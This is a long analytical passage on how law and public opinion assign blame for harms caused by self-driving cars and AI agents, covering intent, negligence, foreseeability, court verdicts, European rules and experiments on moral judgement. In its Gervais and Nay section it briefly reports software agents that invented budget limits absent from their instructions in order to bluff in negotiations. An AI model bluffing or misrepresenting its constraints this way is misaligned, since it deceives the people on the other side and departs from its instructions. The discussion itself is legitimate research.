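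In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an act will harm a particular person (individualised knowledge) from knowing that many acts or a large activity will very probably harm somebody (statistical knowledge). The law generally treats acting with individualised knowledge as much more blameworthy.

Without some such limit, a company could count as intending deaths simply because it grew. Suppose two companies run cars as safe as those in the fleet expected to kill ten people. The company that makes two million trips has about a 10% chance of killing anyone, while the one that makes 200 million is almost certain to. Each pedestrian faces the same danger from a passing car whichever company owns it, so it would be odd if only the larger company's crashes counted as intentional. Victims could also lose compensation, because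 liability insurance commonly excludes harm the insured intended.

The limit becomes harder to apply when a danger is concentrated. A company might know that its software often fails to recognise wheelchairs and will probably kill ten of the 1,000 wheelchair users in one city. The class is fairly small and local, and at least one death is nearly certain. A court might plausibly find intent, though recklessness would be easier to establish. If the company had never tested the software with wheelchairs, the usual claim would be negligence.

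A company's statistical knowledge that deaths will occur counts against it even if it doesn't intend them. Expected deaths are part of the Hand test for negligence, and a company that knows about them and refuses a cheap precaution may be reckless.

### Fault when the software has no mind

Some legal claims require proof of more than carelessness. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Ayres and Balkin worry that replacing people with software could defeat such claims, because present AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of anyone's actual state of mind.

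Ayres and Balkin would hold people and companies responsible for designing, training, using or hosting a program without reasonable care, and the program itself wouldn't be a defendant. They also think using software instead of a human agent shouldn't lighten anyone's duty. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such errors, much as courts ask whether a product has a defective design.

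Ayres and Balkin argue mainly that requirements about states of mind protect human liberty. People who feared being sued for every honest mistake might stop saying useful things. A program has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same allowance. This seems right about the program, but liability can still deter the people who write and use it.

Where the law requires intention, one proposal is to presume that programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of their actions. This is too broad for motion planners. Like Ashton's definition of direct intent, it would treat a planner that overtakes a cyclist in the ordinary way as intending to hit them, because it predicted a small chance of a collision. Limiting the presumption to substantially certain consequences would avoid this problem, and a standard of reasonable care would not need a presumption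 about intention.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law sometimes has good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. On their account, legal intent has never depended only on a person's actual state of mind. Courts enforce a contract against a person who privately meant it as a joke, if the other side reasonably took it seriously. They also convict corporations, which have no minds. So courts could treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or company that deployed the system.

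Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In one, they put obstacles in the way of software agents. In fifty trials, some agents gave up, but none switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, and some agents invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. A company that lets such an agent negotiate can hardly claim that it couldn't have imagined the agent bluffing. The experiments are less informative about crashes. If a car keeps finding new routes to its destination, we can infer that it is pursuing the destination, but not whether a collision on the way was a means or a side effect.

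In criminal law, Gervais and Nay reject attributing guilt to the machine, because it can't be blamed or punished in a morally meaningful way. They ask instead whether the people who deployed it consciously disregarded a substantial risk. Ayres and Balkin also examine the decision to release the system, so the two proposals are similar in practice.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using a machine's features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. If a car records its own risk estimates, this evidence could be quite direct. A log showing that the planner repeatedly rated a manoeuvre as dangerous and chose it anyway would be good evidence that the car's designers could have discovered the problem, though not that any of them had read the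 log.

### What should a developer have foreseen?

Negligence law normally limits liability to foreseeable harms. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems can act in ways that their developers did not program or fully foresee. If courts asked whether a developer could have predicted the exact sequence of events, developers of the least predictable systems would have the easiest time avoiding liability.

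Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls the devices in a home and, while the resident is asleep, switches on the stove and starts a fire. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted this chain of events, and the injured resident will say it was obvious that an agent controlling a stove might start a fire. Both may be right, because they describe the accident at different levels of detail.

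According to Abungu, Herbosch would allow liability as long as the category of harm was foreseeable. Gabriel Weil similarly thinks it should be enough that the developer could anticipate the general risk. Weil applies this to proximate cause, the question of whether an injury is closely enough connected to the careless act. Abungu is more concerned with an earlier question, whether the developer owed the victim any duty of care. Some American states use foreseeability to decide that too, and if a court defines it narrowly, the case can end before anyone examines how careful the developer was.

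Abungu also favours the victim on the ground that developers shouldn't escape liability because of unpredictability they chose. Opaque and unpredictable behaviour results partly from "abstraction choices", in which developers prefer performance to systems they can interpret and control. The argument is persuasive when a more predictable design would have been about as safe, but weaker when the opaque system injures fewer people, since it may then have been the careful choice. Abungu would leave room for that defence, because courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness led to the injury.

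Others disagree about how much the law needs to change. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks existing tort rules are flexible enough, with some adjustment. By contrast, *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that some AI errors really are unforeseeable and proposes basing liability on why the system failed, which would require developers to track where the parts of their systems came from. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* summarises an English legal statement suggesting that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses that a company further down the supply chain failed to test.

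This dispute matters more for general-purpose agents than for cars. A car hitting a cyclist is clearly foreseeable, so the hard question in a crash case is usually whether the company took enough care. An agent that can operate almost any software might cause almost any kind of harm. If the harm only has to be foreseeable as "personal injury", foreseeability excludes very little, and courts must rely on the other stages of a case to limit liability.

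### Necessity and permitted risk

A company might admit that its software steered towards somebody but raise the defence of necessity, arguing that every alternative was worse. English and American courts have been wary of this defence in cases of killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy and eating him to stay alive.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio drew on this body of law in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017). The principles he considers include the ban on intentional killing outside self-defence and the distinction between a justification and an excuse. A justified act was right, or at least permissible. An excused act was wrong, but the person was under such pressure that blame would be unfair. Somebody programming a car at a desk isn't under that kind of pressure, so a company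 would need a justification. A rule that uses a cyclist as a buffer would be hard to justify, since the collision is the means of saving the passenger. A swerve that merely endangers the cyclist is easier to defend if it prevents much greater harm.

The German doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*) applies to ordinary traffic, whereas necessity applies to emergencies. Society accepts some danger from driving in return for its benefits, so a driver who follows the rules and takes proper care isn't guilty of negligence if somebody gets hurt anyway. Permitted risk is more useful than necessity for the car passing between the cyclist and the lorry, because nobody has to prove that the pass prevented a greater harm, only that it stayed within the danger that traffic rules allow. The doctrine doesn't determine where that limit should be, and it is little help when a car must hit one person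 or another.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Keiichi Ito argues that the doctrine of permitted risk has always divided the burden unfairly. Society tolerates the danger of motor vehicles for its own benefit but leaves individual drivers to answer for nearly all the accidents. Ito argues that this arrangement no longer makes sense once software takes over the driver's judgement. Ito would recognise a new justification for accidents in autonomous driving and move liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Manufacturers would contribute to a fund, as in schemes for nuclear damage.

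The proposal fits the idea that people who benefit from a shared risk should share its costs. Victims might also be paid without having to identify a careless engineer. But the proposal could weaken manufacturers' incentive to fit the $4 part. If every manufacturer paid the same contribution, one that left the part out would save $4 a car while the others helped to pay for the accidents. Basing contributions on each fleet's record would restore much of the incentive. Authorities that had to answer for every crash might also become too cautious and keep human drivers on the road even where the software was safer.

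### Verdicts, settlements and the new European rules

The best-known recent verdict involved driver assistance, not a driverless car. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

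Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The punitive award rested on something close to recklessness. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from a law firm that represents defendants, explains that the court thought Tesla's marketing, combined with evidence about its design choices and warnings, could show that it had consciously disregarded known dangers. The dispute was about what Tesla should have expected of inattentive drivers, so it gives little guidance on how a court would judge a planner's choice between two people.

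Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In a brief filed in July 2026, the Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a duty to fit safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, when tugboat owners said that few tugs carried radios. He replied that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation. If "net compensation" means Tesla's own share, the total Tesla owes would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

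The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another case in September 2026, over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. In June Tesla had settled a case about a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving software. Despite its name, that software also required a driver to supervise it, so both cases concerned driver assistance.

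In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself with a safety driver on board. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person on board, called the "user-in-charge", isn't criminally liable for harm the vehicle causes while driving itself, according to the policy institute interface.

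New European Union rules on product liability apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The main test for a defect is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects they introduce through later updates.

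American product liability is closer to negligence than the word "strict" suggests. Ayres and Balkin note that claims about defective designs use a risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits much as Hand did. A European court would have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a car to be, and to do that it would probably also have to consider what a safer car would have cost.

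The mock jurors' reactions gave companies a reason not to calculate, but the European rules can count missing evidence against a manufacturer. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses and can't rebut the presumption. A court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company whose neural network leaves no usable account of how it weighed a cyclist's safety may then need other evidence, such as simulations of the car passing cyclists, to show that the car wasn't defective.

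## Do people judge machines by risk, intention or outcome?

European courts will have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a car to be. Psychologists have studied what people actually expect in two ways. Some describe an accident and ask how wrong it was, while others describe a danger and ask what a car should do. The two sets of answers are not fully consistent, so a company that programmed its cars exactly as the public asked might still face public anger after a crash.

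### The same act by a person and by a machine

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that a person acted in one and a machine in the other. Between 150 and 200 people read each version and rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. They also answered questions such as whether they would have done the same.

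In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. On average, 5,000 people survive either way. When the decision-maker took the certain option, participants judged the politician and the algorithm about equally. When the gamble failed, they rated the politician's decision as more moral and the algorithm's as more harmful, although they considered both decisions equally intentional.

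The politician also got better ratings than the algorithm when the gamble succeeded. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge machines purely by results, since the algorithm had also saved the whole town. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people expect a politician to try to save everyone, and give credit for trying. A machine that fails at the same task may just seem defective.

Participants were also harder on machines in traffic accidents. In one case, a delivery vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. People rated this as more harmful if the vehicle was driverless, and tended to see its action as slightly more intentional. But they were harder on humans in some cases of unfairness, such as when a university recruiter is biased against minority applicants.

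Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They think this also explains the results of an earlier experiment by Bertram Malle and others. In that experiment, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train onto one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. But when Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference they found was in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant.

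### How much weight do harm and intention get?

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gave nine scenarios, eight of them from the book, to 625 people in Britain. The results mostly agreed with the earlier ones, but the effects were smaller. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts how wrong an action seems (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) people think it is, all on scales from 0 to 1:

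$$W_{\text{person}}=0.161+0.204H+0.372I+0.226HI$$

$$W_{\text{machine}}=0.199+0.334H+0.216I+0.158HI$$

| Perceived harm and intention | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| No harm, full intention | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Severe harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge a severe accident considerably more harshly if a machine causes it, but a deliberate act more harshly if a person does it. Hidalgo argues in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people aren't simply biased towards humans, because they would then rate machines' actions as more wrong by the same amount in every case.

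The slogan about intentions and outcomes is too strong, though, because people also judge machines more harshly when harm is intended. Changing a severe accident into severe deliberate harm adds 0.37 to a machine's score, compared with 0.60 for a person. The formula also accounts for about half of the variation in judgements of people but only about a quarter for machines. Either something besides harm and intention affects judgements of machines, or those judgements are noisier.

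*H* measures how harmful people think the action was, which can differ from the actual outcome. People rated the falling-tree accident as more harmful when the car was driverless, even though the pedestrian's injury was the same. They may partly be expressing disapproval when they rate harm. None of the ratings in the formula covers how likely the harm was beforehand, so we can't use the formula to tell whether people would judge a machine by the risk it took.

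### Machines that seem able to plan

Zhang and colleagues suspected that people judge machines differently from humans because they see machines as having less of a mind. They tested two aspects of mind, agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Some participants read that Alice, who acts in every scenario, was human. Others read that she was a machine, in one of four versions that combined high or low agency with high or low experience.

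The machine's level of agency affected how wrong its actions seemed. For a severe accident with no intention behind it, the fitted formulas give a wrongness score of 0.58 for a low-agency machine and 0.41 for a high-agency one, close to the human's 0.37. For severe deliberate harm, the score rises from 0.80 to about 0.95 as agency increases. Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out every term that wasn't statistically significant in both versions of the analysis.

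Zhang and colleagues warn that marketers could use such descriptions to steer public opinion. If a company presented its car as an intelligent driver that thinks ahead, people might be more forgiving of the car's accidents but less forgiving of anything that looked deliberate.

People may also infer a car's character from its driving style. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied ordinary traffic situations in which nobody's life was at stake. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules and whether there was a collision. Character strongly and consistently affected the judgements of both professional ethicists and lay people, while rule-following and collisions had less reliable effects. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the way a self-driving car accelerates, brakes and behaves around other traffic could work like character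 in a human driver. If so, people may judge a car that drives aggressively more harshly than a cautious one after the same collision.

### Choosing who bears the risk

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl ask people, before anything has happened, what a car should do. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes their first experiments, published in 2022, with 1,011 participants in the United States. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people towards one. When the five had a 1% chance of escape, 91% still would. The share fell gradually as the five people's chances improved, reaching 49% at an 80% chance.

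At that point, the two options are equal in expected deaths, because a 20% chance of death for each of five people amounts to one expected death. People who minimise expected deaths might therefore split evenly there, but they would all divert the trolley when the five had a 50% chance of dying. The share willing to divert it had already begun to fall by then, so some participants evidently gave more weight to the probability of an accident than expected deaths would justify.

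Krügel and Uhl then replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car passing road workers, and lowered the accident probabilities to 1% or less. The answers were almost identical to those for the trolley. Participants seem to have compared the two probabilities with each other, regardless of how large or small they were.

A car on a real road has more than two options, so the next study let participants use a slider to move a self-driving car sideways in 99 steps. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same title as the thesis, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of the car between two other vehicles. Red bars showed the chance of hitting each vehicle, which grew as the car got closer to it. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. Each person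 saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one of those vehicles was a bicycle, and whether the participant was aboard the self-driving car.

When each of the other cars had one occupant, people put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers were unequal, they moved it towards the car with fewer people. Increasing the number of occupants in the fuller car from one to five shifted the average position by about nine steps if the self-driving car was empty, and by six or seven if the participant was in it. This difference was not statistically significant.

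These answers show that people care about severity as well as probability, but not how much they care. Suppose the chance of hitting a vehicle halves with every *h* steps of extra distance. If hitting one vehicle would kill *n*<sub>1</sub> people and hitting the other would kill *n*<sub>2</sub>, the position with the fewest expected deaths is

$$\frac{h}{2}\log_2\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

steps from the middle, away from the vehicle with *n*<sub>1</sub>. With five people against one and nobody in the self-driving car, a shift of nine steps is right if the chance halves about every eight steps. If it halves only every 16 steps, participants moved the car half as far as they should have. We would need to know how they read the red bars to tell whether they were minimising expected deaths or giving extra weight to avoiding a collision of any kind.

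Krügel and Uhl (2022), in an earlier version of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, also report that the side of the road mattered. When the self-driving car was empty and the car on the right held five people, the average position did not differ detectably from the middle. They suggest this may come from the German rule that drivers in a traffic jam must leave an emergency lane to the right of the far left lane.

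The largest study of this kind is Krügel and Uhl (2025), *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, with almost 11,000 participants in eight culturally diverse countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and how they did so hardly differed between countries. Participants in the German study had seemed to give cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was of borderline significance. In the international study, participants in no country gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify.

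### Would people accept the risk themselves?

In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. Krügel and Uhl found no such conflict between self-interest and the common good in ordinary traffic, in Germany or in any of the eight countries. In their view, this is because people will accept a small danger for someone else's sake more readily than certain death, just as they might enter a burning building to save a child if they thought they could get out alive.

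This is plausible, but the two kinds of study also asked different questions. The slider study asked where the car should drive, while the conflict in 2016 appeared when people were asked what they would buy. Even in 2016, participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers if that saved more pedestrians, though they approved much less strongly when they imagined themselves or a relative aboard. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, which also covers crashes that were certain to happen, most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even from the passenger's point of view. Part of the contrast may therefore come from asking about moral opinions in one case and purchases in the other, rather than from the difference between small risks and certain deaths.

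Krügel and Uhl suggest a better test, in which participants lose money whenever "their" car has a collision. Researchers could also offer people a choice of taxis at the same price, including one with the collective setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested, which puts slightly more risk on the car to protect other people. If riders knew this and still chose that taxi over one that protected them more, their choice would be much stronger evidence than a slider response.

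### The appeal of staying in lane

People are less willing to weigh risks when they don't know the probabilities. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues asked 1,638 people across two experiments whether a self-driving car should brake in its lane or swerve, when either might hit somebody. Participants' answers varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but less when some were unknown. They then tended to treat staying in lane as a reasonable default, even where it didn't minimise expected loss. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), they preferred staying in lane even with an 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian, if they didn't know the chance of hitting a bystander by swerving.

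In the second experiment, participants judged the car after it had hit someone. The bad result lowered their opinion of staying in lane less than their opinion of swerving. A company might have its cars brake in lane even if swerving would injure slightly fewer people over many emergencies, because the public would be more forgiving of the resulting injuries.

### A policy beforehand and blame afterwards

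A self-driving car between a full car and a car with only a driver in it might move towards the lone driver, as most people in the slider studies would want, and then hit that driver. Under the formula from Zhang and colleagues, people who read about the crash and know who was hurt would judge it more harshly than the same accident with a human driving. If the car's log showed that the software had deliberately moved closer to the lone driver, people might see the crash as more intentional, and its wrongness score could rise from 0.53 towards 0.91.

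The company probably couldn't pass the blame to its software either. In the book's advertising scenarios, participants held the company more responsible for an offensive advert if an AI system had designed it than if an employee had. Mock jurors treated companies more harshly if they had weighed risk against cost, which suggests the same problem.

People can consistently approve of a policy and still want the company to compensate its victims. But if they approved of the car moving towards the lone driver, knowing that this would occasionally lead to a collision, they can't reasonably call the car's position wrong just because a collision happened. They could object if the sensors were faulty or the car had moved further than the policy required.

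The evidence for this clash between policy and blame is indirect. The Hidalgo experiments compare machines with humans, while the slider studies cover only machines. Neither set of studies collected people's judgments of the same lane position both before and after a crash. Meder and colleagues came closer, collecting judgments at both points, but about the choice between staying in lane and swerving.

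### How far can we trust the answers?

*Top-down norms and psychological empowerment* (2025), a study of public acceptance of self-driving cars in China, cautions that people's stated intentions often differ from their actual use of the technology, and that many of its participants had no direct experience of it. Opinions could change once people share the road with these cars every day.

The studies also make it hard to tell how people judge very small risks. Participants in the slider studies knew only that a collision was very unlikely. In the experiment with the road workers, the highest probability was 1%, a thousand times the risk of an ordinary pass if that risk is one in 100,000. Since people gave much the same answers at 1% as when a crash was certain, we can't tell whether they would accept a longer journey to avoid such a small risk. The slider didn't let participants slow down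 or wait, so they never had to trade safety against time.

Many people also had trouble understanding the German survey. Of the 4,104 who began it, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and stayed in the study. The sample matched the German population in age, gender and region, but it excluded people who found the task confusing. Those who remained seem to have understood it. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 knew that the middle position was the safest for them as passengers.

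A picture also leaves out speed, noise and fear. *How does the method change what we measure?* found that text surveys and virtual reality give broadly comparable results for crash dilemmas. This may not hold for ordinary driving, where Cecchini and colleagues found that switching from text to video changed how much character, rules and collisions mattered.

### Should surveys set the planner's weights?

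Hidalgo and colleagues describe how people judge machines and take no position on how they should. But somebody has to choose the weights in a motion planner, and Krügel and Uhl think citizens' judgements are a good source because citizens bear the risks. Krügel and Uhl also argue that people think more impartially about safe distances before they are in a particular situation. A driver who believes in leaving room for cyclists may still squeeze past one when late for work, but a car can follow the driver's considered view every time.

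*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes a different argument, that designers should base a machine's ethics on human decisions "made in the same context". But a car trained on recordings of drivers who are late for work would learn to squeeze past, while one trained on a survey of the same drivers might learn to hold back. If we consult people to find out what they think is right, the survey is the better guide, despite its faults.

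Krügel's thesis sets out several objections to relying on surveys. Nyholm points out that a survey collects preferences, whereas ethics also requires arguments for and against them. Björn Lundgren adds that those preferences may be bad, for example racist. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million judgements about crash dilemmas, found a strong preference for saving younger people over older ones. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects any distinction based on age. A regulator who follows the commission has to decide that some popular preferences don't count, and can't use a survey to make that decision.

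Experts could supply some of the missing arguments. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) collected experts' reasons for how a car should behave in everyday situations. The experts consistently stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users. They also considered trade-offs, such as that staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become dangerous if the car hesitates too long. Researchers can check a reason like that against traffic data, unlike a preference for one slider position given without a reason.

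Krügel and Uhl also appeal to the contractualist idea that a risk is acceptable if the people affected have agreed to it, and suggest that training a car on a representative sample's judgements could count as "aggregate consensus". This seems inadequate, because an average can hide the objections of the people who lose by it. For example, self-driving cars would move slightly closer to someone who always drives to work alone whenever there was a fuller car on the other side, and that person may never have agreed to this. Contractualists would ask whether that person could reasonably reject the policy, which a majority vote doesn't settle.

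Surveys are better used to choose between policies that nobody has strong grounds to reject, for example to decide how much extra total risk to accept in return for a more equal distribution. Even then, designers shouldn't copy people's slider positions directly into a car's software. In the German study, people moved an empty self-driving car closer to a cyclist as the number of people in the car on the other side increased. But they had to assume that a collision would kill the cyclist or everyone in the other car. Suppose that in reality a sideways collision would seriously injure a cyclist 60% of the time and each of five car occupants 5% of the time. Hitting the cyclist would then cause 0.6 expected serious injuries and hitting the car only 0.25, so people with the same concern for reducing harm would move the self-driving car away from the cyclist.

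## Should deployed vehicles be judged by risk standards or by crashes?

When a regulator decides whether a car may use public roads, there are few or no crashes to judge it by, so the rules set a standard of risk. Crash records provide evidence later, but they can make a car that met the standard look bad or a dangerous one look good.

### What regulators require before deployment

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compared UN, EU, German and British rules and found that none of them defines safety or risk. The UN and EU regulations both require the absence of unreasonable risk. They treat the overall risk to people inside and outside the vehicle as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets much the same standard,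 requiring the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The German rules contradict themselves. Under one clause, a vehicle loses its permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which nobody could guarantee for any car. Another allows danger up to the level typical of local traffic. A third requires tests that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. An engineer could therefore take any of the three as the standard, and Nolte and colleagues think it could take court cases to resolve the ambiguity.

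UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says their central principle combines freedom from unreasonable risk with the standard of a competent and careful driver. The UN regulation for approving vehicles isn't in force yet, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months.

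The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, a documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after deployment, according to minutes on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs. The rules also leave room for disagreement about who the careful driver is. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a careful driver. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess how the car behaves.

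### Who may carry the risk

Two official ethics reports go further than these rules. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that governments should license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The commission prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It explains this apparent inconsistency by saying that such programming could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally, which is close to the ex ante contractualist's reason for accepting a vaccine that kills a few unknown people. Germany put the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

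The ban covers the choice between victims in an unavoidable accident. A car can still slow down near a school because children are likely to be there.

An EU expert group said in 2020 that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) highlight the group's recommendations that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls, and that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

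The first recommendation is stricter than the UN and EU standard, which concerns the overall level of risk. The car between the cyclist and the lorry shows the difference. The table's figures for the careful human driver are invented.

| Expected harm per 100,000 passes | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human driver | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Automated car keeping right | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
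| Automated car keeping left | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A car that keeps right poses less total risk than the human driver, but it more than doubles the danger to the cyclist. A car that keeps left is safer for both people. A regulator who looked only at the last column would approve either car.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, object to judging automated cars by total risk alone. They imagine that these cars halve road deaths, but that everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The public might well reject both, despite the lives saved. Koopman and Widen still want total risk to fall, but as one requirement among several, including avoiding negligent driving and not moving danger onto vulnerable groups.

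Total risk can also hide where an improvement comes from. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software might still drive worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety benefit of the braking system makes up for the software's worse driving.

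### What a single crash can show

A driver who reads messages at the wheel may kill a pedestrian or get home safely, depending on whether someone happens to be crossing. Most people blame the driver far more if the pedestrian dies, although the driver did the same thing either way. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1976. Thomas Nagel argued that it conflicts with the common belief that people are to blame only for what they can control.

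Outcome bias is a related mistake in judging the decision itself. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor's decision to perform an operation with a known risk of death. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient survived, even though the doctor had known the same things beforehand in both cases.

Baron and Hershey's participants already knew the risk, so the result told them nothing new about the decision. With a self-driving car we usually don't know the risk, and then a crash is evidence about it. Suppose a fleet drives past schools a million times. If its software is careful, it hits a child once in ten million passes on average, and if it is careless, once in a million. Suppose also that we start out thinking either is equally likely. After *k* collisions, the odds that the software is careless are

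$$10^{k}e^{-0.9}$$

to 1. One collision makes carelessness about 80% likely. No collisions at all would make carefulness only about 71% likely, since even careless software has a 37% chance of getting through a million passes without hitting anyone. It is therefore reasonable to investigate after a crash, and unreasonable to treat a clean record as proof of safety until the record is very long.

### How many miles are enough?

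For deaths, the required length is easy to calculate. If a fleet kills people at a rate of *λ* per mile, and the deaths are independent, the chance of none in *N* miles is *e*<sup>−*λN*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The recent American traffic death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower, a fleet has to drive about 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million miles with one death.

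A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would still average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Waiting for proof about deaths would keep many such fleets off the road, but a regulator who didn't wait would have to use less serious crashes to predict fatal ones. Koopman and Widen doubt how well that prediction works, partly because a single faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes with no warning in the earlier record.

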